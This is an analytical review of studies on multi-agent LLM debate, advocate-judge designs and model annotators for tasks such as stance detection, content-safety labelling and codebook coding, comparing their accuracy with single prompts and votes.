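Mixing strong and weak models can make debate worse. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared each group's vote before debate with its vote after two rounds, using 100 questions per task and repeating each test five times. Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. The average change was −3.4 points on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU, and +0.3 on GSM8K. Many of the individual changes are within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten groups did worse on CommonsenseQA.

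The largest loss came from one Llama and two Mistral agents, whose voting accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Groups with a majority of strong agents could also lose accuracy, as two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent fell from 74.6% to 72.4% on CommonsenseQA. A group with one agent from each model, however, improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU. Multiple-choice tasks suffered more than mathematics here, the reverse of what Choi and colleagues found, so the type of task alone doesn't predict the effect of debate.

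Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling them that only correct answers would earn a payoff did not reliably help, and in many cases they abandoned more right answers.

### Conformity and second thoughts

Asking a model the same question again can be enough to change its answer, so a change after reading other agents' responses isn't necessarily caused by them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these effects with five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. When the agents disagreed, each one answered again under three separate conditions: seeing no other answers, seeing the other agents' answers alone, and seeing those answers with reasons. This produced 5,200 agent-question pairs.

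In 37% of cases, the agent changed its answer without seeing anyone else's. In the other 3,277 cases, it adopted another agent's answer 29.3% of the time after seeing the other agents' answers without their reasons, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. In another 487 cases, the agent switched to another's answer only when it also saw the reasons.

| When the answer changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
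|---|---|---|---|
| With no other answers shown | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only with others' answers shown | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only with reasons shown as well | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The first row illustrates the correction-harm formula. The agents began with 36.9% accuracy on these disputed questions. When they reconsidered without seeing other agents' answers, they corrected 22% of their wrong answers and spoiled 24% of their right ones, yet accuracy rose to 42.2% because there were many more wrong answers to fix. When they saw other agents' answers and reasons, accuracy rose to 45.9%.

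The majority vote did not show that second improvement. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 76.22% of the time on first answers, and 77.35% of the time both after agents reconsidered alone and after they read one another's answers with reasons. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the other answers corrected the vote on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens. Without this control, the 1.1-point gain would have seemed to come from the exchange, although agents could get it by answering twice.

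The share of answers that a model changes without any outside influence varies widely between models. On the same benchmark, it was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. It also depends on the wording of the prompt. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when asked to reconsider and 8.8% when asked only to answer again.

Conformity corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled, but its benefit was limited by how few peers were correct. Among agents that were wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 49% had no correct peer, and only 11% faced a majority of correct peers. Hao and colleagues also used the answer key to control how many of four peers were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One correct peer was therefore rarely enough to overcome a wrong majority,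 and a vote would usually have given the same answer.

Models adopted a peer's wrong answer much more often when it came with a plausible argument. On questions selected because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, it adopted a single peer's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it saw only the answer and 87.0% when it also saw an argument. The same arguments raised the rate from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. Hao and colleagues also tried an instruction encouraging independence in the agents most likely to switch. It reduced switches to both correct and wrong answers, with no detectable change in accuracy. To improve accuracy, a system would need some evidence of which answer is right.

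### The order in which agents read answers

The order in which agents present the same answers can change the result of a debate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about logical deduction and geometric shapes in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026). When they placed the agents with correct answers last, debate accuracy rose by 22.8 points on both tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, but by only about 3 to 4 points with GPT-4o-mini. A fixed order and a random order gave similar accuracy.

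Sorting agents this way requires the answer key, so the result measures how strongly position can influence agents but isn't a usable method. To avoid needing the key, Zhang and colleagues placed the most supported answer last. This improved accuracy by 8.8 points on logical deduction with Qwen2.5-3B and by 2.0 points with GPT-4o-mini. But the rule pushes agents toward the majority answer, which a plain vote would select anyway, so it needs to be more accurate than a vote to be worth using.

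The order of the responses doesn't always matter. Hao and colleagues found that it made little difference to GPT-4o on a set of graduate science questions. A moderation team can test its own agents by shuffling the responses and counting how many final labels change.

### Product attributes, where debate beat a vote

One classification study found that debate did better than a vote using the same number of calls. In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) gave GPT-4o a product's picture, title and category and asked it to choose from a fixed list an attribute that the text doesn't state, such as a neckline or a shape. They compared one call, a vote over ten calls, and a debate between two agents over five rounds, counting the agents' initial independent answers as the first round.

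| Products (accuracy, %) | One call | Vote of ten | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 85.66 | 87.17 | 88.95 |
| Footwear | 80.48 | 82.88 | 82.71 |
| Jewelry and accessories | 91.87 | 92.72 | 93.23 |
| Food | 90.26 | 90.26 | 91.04 |
| Home | 82.41 | 83.15 | 85.78 |
| All 1,610 products | 85.68 | 86.69 | 87.91 |

Debate's lead of 1.2 points is probably too high, because the 87.91% score uses the best number of rounds for each product category, chosen after the scores were known. With a fixed five rounds, Huang and Caragea report 86.83% overall, although their category scores imply about 87.2%. Either way, debate led the vote by half a point or less at ten calls. The best fixed setting, two agents and two rounds, scored 87.42% with only four calls and beat the ten-call vote by 0.7 points, or about 12 products.

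The task may still suit debate better than most. One agent can overlook a detail in a picture, and another agent's reason can point it to something it can check. Huang and Caragea give the example of comparing package dimensions in the text with the apparent size in the image. Home products, where such clues may matter most, account for about 60% of the reported lead. Stance labels offer less to check, and in tests by Elahi and colleagues, debating every item lowered scores on them by up to 8.2 points. The vote was also a fairly weak competitor on the product task. Voting over ten samples of GPT-4o gained only one point over a single call, which suggests that the samples shared many of the same mistakes.

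The small group may also have helped. With two rounds, accuracy was 87.42% with two agents, 86.77% with three, 85.22% with four and 86.15% with five. Mixing models of different strength also had a drawback. When Llama 3.2 debated the much weaker Phi-3.5, Llama's answers tended to get worse, while Phi changed about 800 answers in the first exchange and corrected about 500.

Part of the gain may have come from agents reconsidering their own answers rather than from reading one another's. The debate prompt asks each agent to reconsider, and Huang and Caragea did not test agents that do so without seeing the others' answers. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, reconsidering alone improved the vote by 1.1 points, more than the 0.7-point lead of the best fixed debate in Huang and Caragea's study.

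## Advocates, experts and a judge

Agents that revise freely sometimes abandon a correct answer because the others disagree. Assigned roles prevent this because each advocate has to defend one label to the end, and a judge then chooses between their arguments. But the advocates don't choose their own labels, so there are no independent votes to count, and any mistake the judge makes becomes the system's final answer.

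### COLA on an ambiguous post

Lan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Stance Detection with Collaborative Role-Infused LLM-Based Agents*, introduced the best-known design of this kind. Their system, COLA, labels a post as in favor of, against or neutral toward a named target. It uses one model in seven calls:

1. Three experts read the post. A linguist comments on grammar and word choice, a domain specialist explains the people and events and how they relate to the target, and a heavy social media user describes the tone and implied meaning. None of them picks a label.
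2. Three advocates, one for each label, read the post and all three analyses. Each must find the three pieces of evidence that best support its assigned label and argue for it.
3. A judge reads the post and the three arguments, and chooses a label.

Each advocate generates its argument once, without access to the others' arguments, so COLA would not count as a debate under Motger and colleagues' definition, which requires several rounds.

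This table uses an ambiguous post from *MPRF* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and invented outputs to show what each stage passes on. The target is the statement "Climate Change is a Real Concern". The writer says climate change is real and deserves attention, but also that it is "not the end of the world", that many people exaggerate its effects, and that there are bigger issues.

| Agent | Reads | Passes on |
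|---|---|---|
| Linguist | the post | The writer grants a point, then plays it down |
| Climate specialist | the post and the target | The writer accepts that climate change is happening |
| Social media user | the post | The tone is calm and a little tired of alarm |
| Advocate for "favor" | the post and the analyses | The writer says the issue deserves attention |
| Advocate for "against" | the post and the analyses | The writer thinks people exaggerate the threat |
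| Advocate for "neutral" | the post and the analyses | Every concession comes with a qualification |
| Judge | the post and the three arguments | "against" |

Suppose the gold label is "favor", because the target claims only that climate change is a real concern and the writer agrees. The specialist's observation supports this label, but the judge doesn't read the experts' analyses, so it never sees the observation if the advocate for "favor" leaves it out. Nobody replies to the advocate for "against" either, to point out that a person can dislike exaggeration and still be concerned. And since all three advocates write a full case whether or not the post supports it, a fluent argument for the wrong label can look as strong as the argument for the right one. As with revision in a debate, the arguments help only if they correct more of the judge's labels than they make wrong.

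### MPRF's scored reasoning paths

MPRF, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, doesn't assign labels. The same model reads the post in four ways, looking at its sentiment, its facts, its references to expert opinion and its references to public opinion. Each of these reasoning paths ends in a label of its own choosing. The model then scores each path from 1 to 10 for relevance (r), strength of evidence (e) and logical consistency (l), and combines the scores:

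s = 0.4r + 0.3e + 0.3l

If any of the three scores is below 5, the model rewrites the path and scores it again. Each path adds the square of its score to its label's total, so a path that scores 8 adds 64 and one that scores 5 adds 25. The label with the largest total wins.

On the climate post, the sentiment path chose "neutral" and the other three chose "against", which won. The scores can rarely reverse a three-to-one split. A path with a perfect 10 can outvote three equally scored paths only if each of the three scores below about 5.8. The scores therefore matter mostly when no label has a majority, such as when the paths split two against two.

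The three votes for "against" were also far from independent, because they all came from one debatable reading of the post. The factual and public-opinion paths both relied on the remark that many people exaggerate, and the expert path relied on the similar point that the writer plays down the danger.

### The gains that COLA and MPRF first reported

Lan and colleagues tested COLA with GPT-3.5 on tweets from the SemEval-2016 dataset about six targets, including Hillary Clinton, atheism and climate change. They measured performance as the average of F1 for "favor" and F1 for "against". COLA averaged about 70 across the six targets, compared with 45 for a direct prompt and 47 for a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

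Much of that 25-point lead came from targets on which the direct prompt almost completely failed. On atheism, for example, the direct prompt scored 9.1 and COLA scored 70.8. With Flan-UL2, which did better on the direct prompt, COLA raised the average only from 65.5 to 68.2.

An ablation, a test that removes one part of a system at a time, suggests that the advocates matter more than the experts. Without the experts, COLA's average fell from about 70 to 67. Without the advocates, the judge read the experts' analyses directly and the average fell to 59. But removing the advocates also removes three model calls and most of the reasoning about labels, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of opposing arguments. A judge that wrote three rounds of its own reasoning would be a better control.

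MPRF's reported scores were higher still, averaging 82.4 for GPT-3.5 on the same six targets. With Mistral-7B, removing the weighted combination lowered the average from 84.0 to 79.3. But three different ablations have exactly the same scores on all six targets: dropping the sentiment path, weighting the three criteria equally, and weighting the four paths equally. This looks like a copying error, and it makes the other ablation figures less convincing.

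### Five methods on 15 models

*A Systematic Comparison of Prompting and Multi-Agent Methods for LLM-based Stance Detection* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tested both systems against stronger prompts. It ran five methods on 15 models, from open models with 7 billion parameters to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The 14 subtasks came from four datasets: six from SemEval-2016, three about American politicians (P-Stance), four about the COVID-19 pandemic, and one covering many topics (VAST).

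The direct prompt is an instruction to give a label without explanation. StSQA adds one worked example with its reasoning. Auto-CoT has the model reason about a collection of posts, groups the results by similarity, and puts one example from each group in the prompt.

| Method | Calls per post | Average F1 (%) | Models on which it beat the direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 1 | 61.7 | – |
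| StSQA | 1 | 73.6 | 15 of 15 |
| Auto-CoT | 2 or more | 73.7 | 14 of 15 |
| COLA | 7 | 68.9 | 13 of 15 |
| MPRF | 12 or more | 62.9 | 9 of 15 |

COLA beat the direct prompt by 7.2 points but trailed each of the prompts with examples by almost five. StSQA, which uses a single call per post, beat both role systems on all 15 models. The better prompt for each model beat the better role system by an average of 6.5 points.

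COLA did worse than the direct prompt on only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, but the direct prompt worked best on those two. With Claude Haiku 4.5, COLA beat the direct prompt by almost 10 points. Two models from one developer are not enough to show that strong models no longer benefit from roles.

COLA's lead over the direct prompt also shrank in the new test, from 25 points to 9 with GPT-3.5 on the six SemEval targets. MPRF averaged 62.2 with the same model and targets, about 20 points below its original result. Dai and colleagues note that earlier studies differ in data splits, models and evaluation details, any of which could contribute to such a gap.

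### Missing runs, a checked example and a missing argument

MPRF's average of 62.9 understates how well it did on most models, because it includes four models on which MPRF didn't finish all 14 subtasks. It finished 9 on each of two small DeepSeek models, 6 on a third and 11 on Qwen2.5-7B, and it averaged only 19.7 on the smallest DeepSeek model. On the 11 models where it finished every subtask, it averaged 67.5, compared with 62.9 for the direct prompt and 70.7 for COLA. MPRF therefore helps most models, but it helps less than COLA and costs more. The failed runs still matter, because a method that often fails to finish is a problem in practice.

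Auto-CoT also had problems with Claude Haiku 4.5. It finished 10 subtasks and scored about 44 on posts about Donald Trump and Joe Biden, where every other method scored at least 78. The most likely cause of the low score is that answers were formatted or extracted incorrectly. Without such a failure, Auto-CoT's average would have been slightly higher.

StSQA had an advantage over the role systems because a person checked its worked example, which put a little human-labeled information in the prompt. This can't be the main reason that the prompts did better, because Auto-CoT did equally well with examples that nobody checked. However, Auto-CoT needs a collection of posts to draw from, while COLA can label a post without one. The direct prompt forbade reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of StSQA's and Auto-CoT's gain came from reasoning and how much from examples.

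A detail of the prompt may have hurt COLA's performance. In the original, the judge receives arguments for all three labels. In the version that Dai and colleagues print, the prompt includes only the arguments for "favor" and "against", though the judge can still choose "none". If they used this version, the judge never received the neutral advocate's argument.

The scores fit this explanation. P-Stance has only two labels, so no argument is missing, and COLA averaged 82.9 on it, slightly above StSQA's 82.2. On the other 11 subtasks, which have three labels, COLA averaged 65.1 and StSQA 71.3. P-Stance is also the easiest and most political dataset, so COLA may do better there for other reasons. Rerunning the test with the third argument added would show whether its absence explains the gap. Even if COLA then matched StSQA, it would still need seven model calls to StSQA's one.

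### Argument classification, where the judge's own prompt is the baseline

*Multi-Agent Dialectical Refinement for Enhanced Argument Classification* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) has the control that COLA lacks. Its system, MAD-ACC, uses six model calls to label parts of student essays as the main claim, a supporting claim or a premise. A manager ranks the three labels, and two advocates defend the top two in random order. Each advocate speaks twice and reads what the other has written. A judge then decides the label. The manager and advocates use Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge uses the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

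| System | Calls | Macro-F1 (%) | F1 on supporting claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, direct prompt | 1 | 78.5 | 57.0 |
| Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 79.2 | 58.5 |
| Pro, with the judge's rules | 1 | 84.9 | 72.5 |
| MAD-ACC | 6 | 85.7 | 74.5 |

MAD-ACC scored 7.2 points higher than the direct prompt. A single call with the judge's model and rules scored 6.4 points higher, so the debate added 0.8 points. On a test set of 1,266 items, that is about a dozen labels, and it may be due to chance. A model that Cabessa and colleagues had trained on similar essays scored 89.5%.

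The debate can still help on individual items. In one essay, the phrase "an apartment is more expensive" sounds like a fact supporting another point, so the manager labeled it a premise. One advocate pointed out that the rest of the paragraph responds to it, which makes it a claim, and the judge agreed. But the manager's ranking also adds a new source of error, because no advocate argues for the correct label if it comes third.

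### Posts that combine text and images

*MM-StanceDet* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends COLA's design to posts with pictures. The system first retrieves three similar posts, with their labels and reasoning, from the training data. One agent analyzes the text, another analyzes the image, and a third looks for conflicts between them. Three advocates then argue for three rounds, and a judge looks for weaknesses in their arguments before deciding. If each advocate speaks in every round, this takes 13 calls to GPT-4o-mini. Lu and colleagues report about 4,800 tokens and 27 seconds per post.

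The paper describes the system as consistently better than all baselines, but it had the best score on only 6 of 12 targets when training data for the target was available, and on 4 of 10 when it wasn't. Over the 12 targets, it averaged 66.6, compared with 56.2 for a single GPT-4 Vision prompt and 65.6 for BridgeTower, an older model for text and images. The system also had labeled examples to consult, so its 10-point lead over GPT-4 Vision can't be attributed to the agents alone.

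The ablation partly separates the effects of retrieval and debate. Removing either one lowered the scores, and removing the analysis stage lowered them most. With only the text and image analyses, the system scored 68.9 on one target and 68.4 on another, compared with 70.1 and 71.9 for the full system. Everything else, including the conflict agent, the retrieved examples, the debate and the judge's self-criticism, therefore added 1.2 and 3.5 points.

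### Hate speech under different guidelines

In hate-speech classification, the advocates may disagree because they follow different guidelines. *PREDICT* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that hate-speech datasets use different labeling criteria, which makes it hard to train a detector that works on all of them. Its agents take perspectives from these criteria and debate the label. The comment about Millbrook could be offensive under a guideline that protects any group and harmless under one that protects only certain groups. Both advocates could be right, and the judge would have to choose a guideline rather than find a mistake. A platform with a single policy can avoid this problem by putting the policy in the prompt.

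*From Ground Trust to Truth* (Yu, Yun et al., 2025) adapts the idea to comments on Korean political news. One agent explains why a comment is offensive and another why it isn't. Each then responds to the other's explanation, and a judge decides, for five calls in total. The paper compares this method with a 15-call vote, in which three models each answered five different prompts, and with a vote of five smaller classifiers trained on older datasets.

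The debate and the 15-call vote each labeled about 80% of comments offensive on most topics, while the trained classifiers labeled between 55% and 63% offensive. On comments about the presidential office, the debate and the vote agreed 83.6% of the time. Two systems that each flag 80% of comments would agree on 68% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.49.

The comments had no human labels, so Yu and colleagues combined the systems' outputs into substitute gold labels. Against those labels, a carefully designed single prompt did about as well as the more expensive methods. This comparison measures agreement with the other systems rather than accuracy, so the language models could score well even if they all mislabeled ordinary political anger as abuse.

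*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes a system that detects veiled hate speech more accurately and fairly than established prompting methods. The stance results suggest that the size of such a gain depends heavily on the baselines' prompts.

### Content safety and the effect of a third round

*Aetheria* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classifies text and images as harmful or safe. A supporter agent retrieves similar past cases from a library of 3,000. Then, over two rounds, a strict debater looks for risks and a lenient one looks for innocent explanations. The judge labels the item safe if an innocent explanation is well supported. If not, it labels the item harmful if a risk is confirmed, and safe otherwise. This takes six calls and about 11,700 tokens per item, not counting the step that turns images into text.

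The main baselines were small safety classifiers that received the same image descriptions. On text, Aetheria's F1 was 0.92 and the best baseline scored 0.90. On text with images, the scores were 0.84 and 0.75. These comparisons combine the effects of debate, stronger models and retrieved cases, but the ablations separate them.

| Version (F1) | Text | Images | Text with images |
|---|---|---|---|
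| Full system | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| No supporter or retrieved cases | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Strict debater only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Lenient debater only | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Judge only | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Removing the whole debate reduced performance more than removing retrieval did. But on text with images, either debater alone scored within 0.01 of the full system. Most of the gain there came from having one agent analyze the item before the judge did, and a second agent with the opposite view added almost nothing. On images alone, the opposing view helped more, raising the score by 0.05 over the better single debater.

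The judge-only version is also a weak control, because the judge's rules refer to what the two debaters have shown and this version has no debate. A fairer test would use a single prompt instructing the judge to look for risks and innocent explanations itself.

More rounds did not help. In a separate run on 1,286 items with text and images, F1 was 0.8501 after one round, 0.8502 after two and 0.8459 after three. Between the second and third rounds, recall fell from 0.874 to 0.866 and precision barely changed, so the system missed more harmful items. This contradicts the suggestion by He et al. that a third round may make the system too quick to flag content. All of these differences are small, and nearly all the benefit came from the first round.

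### A safety judge built from small models

Small models may gain more from roles. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, built a classifier that labels a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe. It first picks out clear refusals, then selects five safety questions that suit the case and removes meaningless text from the response. A critic and a defender debate the questions, and a judge gives a risk score from 1 to 10, which determines the label. With one call per step, one round of debate takes six calls, and each further round adds two.

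The new system was tested on HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 responses with human labels. GPT-4o, judging alone with the same rubric, reached a kappa of 0.759. The table compares the system with JailJudge, an earlier multi-agent judge, with both running on the same small model.

| Small model | JailJudge (kappa) | Critic, defender and judge (kappa) | Cost relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.433 | 0.523 | 18% |
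| Qwen3-4B | 0.512 | 0.644 | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.563 | 0.653 | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.555 | 0.733 | 46% |

The best small-model panel came close to GPT-4o at less than half the price, as of mid-2025. The true performance gap may be slightly smaller than measured. Annotators rechecked a label when the first human score, GPT-4o's score and a DeepSeek model's score were more than two points apart. This made them more likely to catch a human error when GPT-4o's score differed than when GPT-4o made the same error.

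Lin and colleagues also report that the system beats single prompts on matched small models and that a few rounds of debate give most of the gain. JailJudge uses the same underlying model, so the comparison with it shows that the design matters. But the designs differ in more than the debate. The selected questions and cleaned-up text might help a single small model almost as much, and they would take far less compute than several rounds of debate.

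### Learning from misjudged debates

When the right argument appears in a debate and the judge still chooses the wrong label, more debate is unlikely to help. The judge needs to learn which arguments to rely on, so He et al. add an agent called the curator. After a batch of items, the curator receives the gold labels and the records of the debates that ended in the wrong label. It works out where each debate went wrong, writes a short list of warning signs, and adds the list to the case library. The supporter can then retrieve these warning signs for similar items, so the system changes without retraining.

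They tested the idea on four batches of 250 items with text and images. One version started with an empty library and added every item it processed, and the other had no library. On the fourth batch, the version with the library scored 0.871 and the other 0.825. On the third, which was easier, the library lowered the score by 1.3 points, perhaps because the retrieved cases raised doubts about items that the system would otherwise have labeled correctly.

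The gain on the fourth batch is promising, but it may not come from the lessons of misjudged debates. The library contained all the earlier items, including those the system had labeled correctly, while the comparison version had no examples. On stance detection, a single worked example raised the average score of a one-call prompt by 12 points. Giving the curator's cases to a single agent would test whether the debate still adds anything.

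## Discussion between model annotators working from a codebook

Researchers who study interviews, transcripts or posts often label them by hand, using a codebook that defines each label, or code, and explains how to treat borderline cases. Several groups have copied this procedure with language models. The agents in these systems choose their own labels, unlike advocates, and usually discuss only the items they disagree on.

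### The human procedure

*Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps for coding texts. At least two trained coders label the same texts without seeing each other's labels. The team then measures how well they agree, often with Cohen's kappa, where a value of 0.61 or more counts as substantial agreement. The coders discuss their disagreements, and a third person decides any that remain.

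Discussion can settle an item's label and also reveal a gap in the codebook. Suppose two coders disagree about the Millbrook comment because the codebook doesn't say whether the people of a town count as a group. They could just choose a label for that comment, but adding a rule would also cover every later joke about a rival town.

In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for seven datasets and used the annotators' disagreements only to improve the guidelines. Ten professional annotators first labeled about 50 items from each dataset. The team then answered their questions and revised the guidelines. After that, five annotators labeled each of 1,500 items per dataset without seeing one another's labels.

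### Why agreement can rise while accuracy doesn't

Suppose two coders label 100 comments as "offensive" or "not offensive". Both are right on 70, both are wrong on 10, and they disagree on 20, with each coder right on half of those. Each coder is therefore right on 80 comments. They discuss the 20 disagreements and settle them all, but choose the right label for only 10. Agreement has risen from 80% to 100%, while accuracy is still 80%. The coders never discuss the 10 comments that both got wrong, so those errors remain.

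Agreement on the first labels is better evidence of accuracy if the coders don't share too many errors. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026), two copies of GPT-4o-mini coded texts from education, law, sociology and medicine. The copies agreed with a kappa above 0.85 on every code, but their F1 scores against the human labels ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 and averaged 0.68.

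Both copies labeled the texts at a temperature of 0, a setting at which a model almost always picks the most probable next word. High agreement between two such copies mostly shows that the model gives the same answer twice. Kim and Mitchell acknowledge that coders built on one model can be consistently wrong in the same way.

### Three different models and expert labels

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested discussion between different models on 200 items from each of five expert-labeled datasets. Three models each read the guidelines, reasoned step by step and gave a label. If the labels differed, every model read all the labels and reasons and relabeled the item, up to twice. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. Each item therefore took between three and nine calls.

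The three panels tested included zero, one or two reasoning models (models trained to reason at length before answering). With all three, discussion did better than a vote on the agents' first labels, but it still fell short of the oracle ceiling, the share of items on which at least one agent's first label was right.

However, the vote was a fairly weak baseline because the first labels came from a step-by-step prompt. That prompt lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points for each of the four non-reasoning models that Tseng and colleagues tested. The table shows the best of those four models under each prompt, along with the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

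| Task (accuracy, %) | Labels | Best ordinary model, step by step | Best ordinary model, direct prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two names in a financial document | 22 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 73.0 |
| Stance of a sentence on monetary policy | 3 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| Type of contract clause | 32 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Function of a passage in a court decision | 7 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 46.5 |
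| Role of a passage in a research abstract | 5 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

The direct prompt did better than the step-by-step prompt on every task, by an average of 1.7 points. Some of the gain from discussion may therefore only have recovered points lost by using the step-by-step prompt.

One panel combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude alone averaged 72.9% over the five tasks, while Gemini averaged 68.7% and GPT-4o 67.8% with the direct prompt. During discussion, Claude rarely changed its label, whether it was right or wrong, and the other two revised theirs more often, so a discussion like this tends to move the panel toward Claude's answers. That improves on the vote when Claude is the best member, but a team could get much the same improvement from one call to Claude.

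Tseng and colleagues conclude that discussion outperforms individual models. Their comparison starts from the agents' step-by-step labels, so it doesn't show that discussion beats the best of those models with its best prompt. With 200 items per task, each score also has a standard error of about three points, or slightly less for contract clauses.

By contrast, agreement became nearly perfect on all five tasks, and fewer than 10 items remained in dispute after the second round. One of those tasks was labeling passages from court decisions, where no single model labeled even half correctly. Unless discussion greatly raised accuracy on that task, the agents agreed on many wrong labels.

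### Two copies of one model compared with a single coder

Borchers and colleagues compared discussion more directly with a single agent. They used 579 segments of conversation from online mathematics tutoring and a codebook with eight codes, such as "greeting", "instruction" and "encouragement". A segment could have several codes, so each code was a separate yes-or-no decision. Two agents running on the same model labeled a segment and discussed their differences. If they still disagreed, a third agent decided. The baseline was one agent with the same model and codebook. The full analysis covered 77,273 decisions and six open models.

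| Model (agreement with human codes, %) | Single agent | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| Phi-3 14B | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| WizardLM 2 7B | 87.2 | 85.6 |
| OpenHermes 7B | 85.8 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5 | 81.6 |

Discussion never gave a meaningful improvement overall, and it clearly hurt the smallest model. Borchers and colleagues also compared discussion with a single agent for each combination of model, code, personas and temperature. After correction for the number of tests, 65 of these 432 comparisons significantly favored the single agent and five significantly favored discussion. All five involved OpenHermes and the code "guiding feedback".

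The scores in the table look high mainly because most of the codes are rare. The human coders assigned "technical or logistics" to 0.43% of segments and the most common code to 26.2%, averaging 7.6% over the eight codes. At those rates, a program that never assigned any code would match the human coding about 92.4% of the time, more often than any system in the table. The results are good evidence that discussion didn't help, but weak evidence of how well any of the models can find a code when it is present.

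The codebook was also unusually well developed, because an earlier project had refined it and tested its reliability. Borchers and colleagues suggest that discussion might help more with a rougher codebook or with agents from different model families. They cite an earlier test on students' written reflections, in which one agent with a few worked examples reached 82.8% agreement with human labels and a multi-agent system reached 79.5%.

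### Personas and temperature

To make the two agents less alike, Borchers and colleagues gave them personas: bold and dominant, empathetic and open-minded, or balanced and reflective. They tested all six pairings at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

With four of the six models, agents were less likely to agree immediately when they had different personas. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced immediate agreement with every model. It multiplied the odds of immediate agreement by 0.59 for DeepSeek-R1 and by 0.07 for OpenHermes. If two agents agreed immediately 90% of the time, multiplying the odds by 0.07 would lower that to about 39%.

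The accuracy of the final codes barely changed. Whether the personas matched had no detectable effect with any model, and higher temperatures slightly reduced accuracy with two of them. This would be expected if a persona mainly changes an agent's manner, because a bold copy and an empathetic copy of the same model may argue for longer but still draw on the same knowledge of tutoring.

The discussions also contained little reasoning. Borchers and colleagues read 150 conversations in which OpenHermes agents had correctly added or removed "guiding feedback", the one code on which discussion reliably helped. The agents gave a reason in only about 80 of 900 turns, although their instructions asked for one. Sometimes they misreported earlier codes. One agent discussing the segment "We found them" referred to a tutor's question about factors that wasn't in the segment. Du and colleagues found that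 debate lost its advantage when agents saw one another's answers without the reasoning, so agents that rarely give reasons probably gain little from discussion.

Kim and Mitchell's GPT-4o-mini coders argued more coherently. They cited the code's definition, acknowledged the other coder's view and explained where they disagreed, though they sometimes repeated an argument. They did not ask the clarifying questions that human coders use to find out why they read a text differently. In some cases one coder quickly accepted the other's reading, and both ended up with the wrong label.

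### Codebook length and unresolved disagreement

Kim and Mitchell's system also revises the instructions, as human teams do. The two coders consider one code at a time and mark it as present, absent or undecidable. They discuss conflicts for up to three rounds, and when they agree, they write a rule for similar cases. Both then label the whole dataset again with the discussion and the new rules in their prompts.

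Before any discussion, accuracy was higher for codes with shorter descriptions. Kim and Mitchell suggest that models lose track of the relevant details in long inputs. But easier codes may need less explanation. Their examples include a short description for the ban on torture in the European Convention on Human Rights and a long one for the right to a fair trial, which has many conditions and exceptions. They tried to account for difficulty by measuring specialized and ambiguous vocabulary, but these measures did not explain the result. However, a rule written in plain words can still be hard to apply, and the study had only 20 codes. Giving the same code a short and a long description would be a better test.

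Surprisingly, accuracy on the second pass was higher for codes whose discussions had lasted longer and had resolved fewer conflicts. It was even higher when the coders had correctly resolved a smaller share of their conflicts. Kim and Mitchell conclude that arguing over borderline cases clarifies what a code covers, even without agreement, and recommend that designers provoke debate on ambiguous tasks.

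The pattern could arise without any benefit from debate. If a code is easy, two copies of a model will conflict only on its hardest items. Those conflicts will be long and often unresolved, while overall accuracy is high because the other items are easy. Kim and Mitchell measured how much disagreement occurred but did not vary it, so they can't separate the two explanations. In their analysis of the improvement from discussion, by contrast, codes improved more when fewer conflicts and fewer "undecidable" labels remained afterward.

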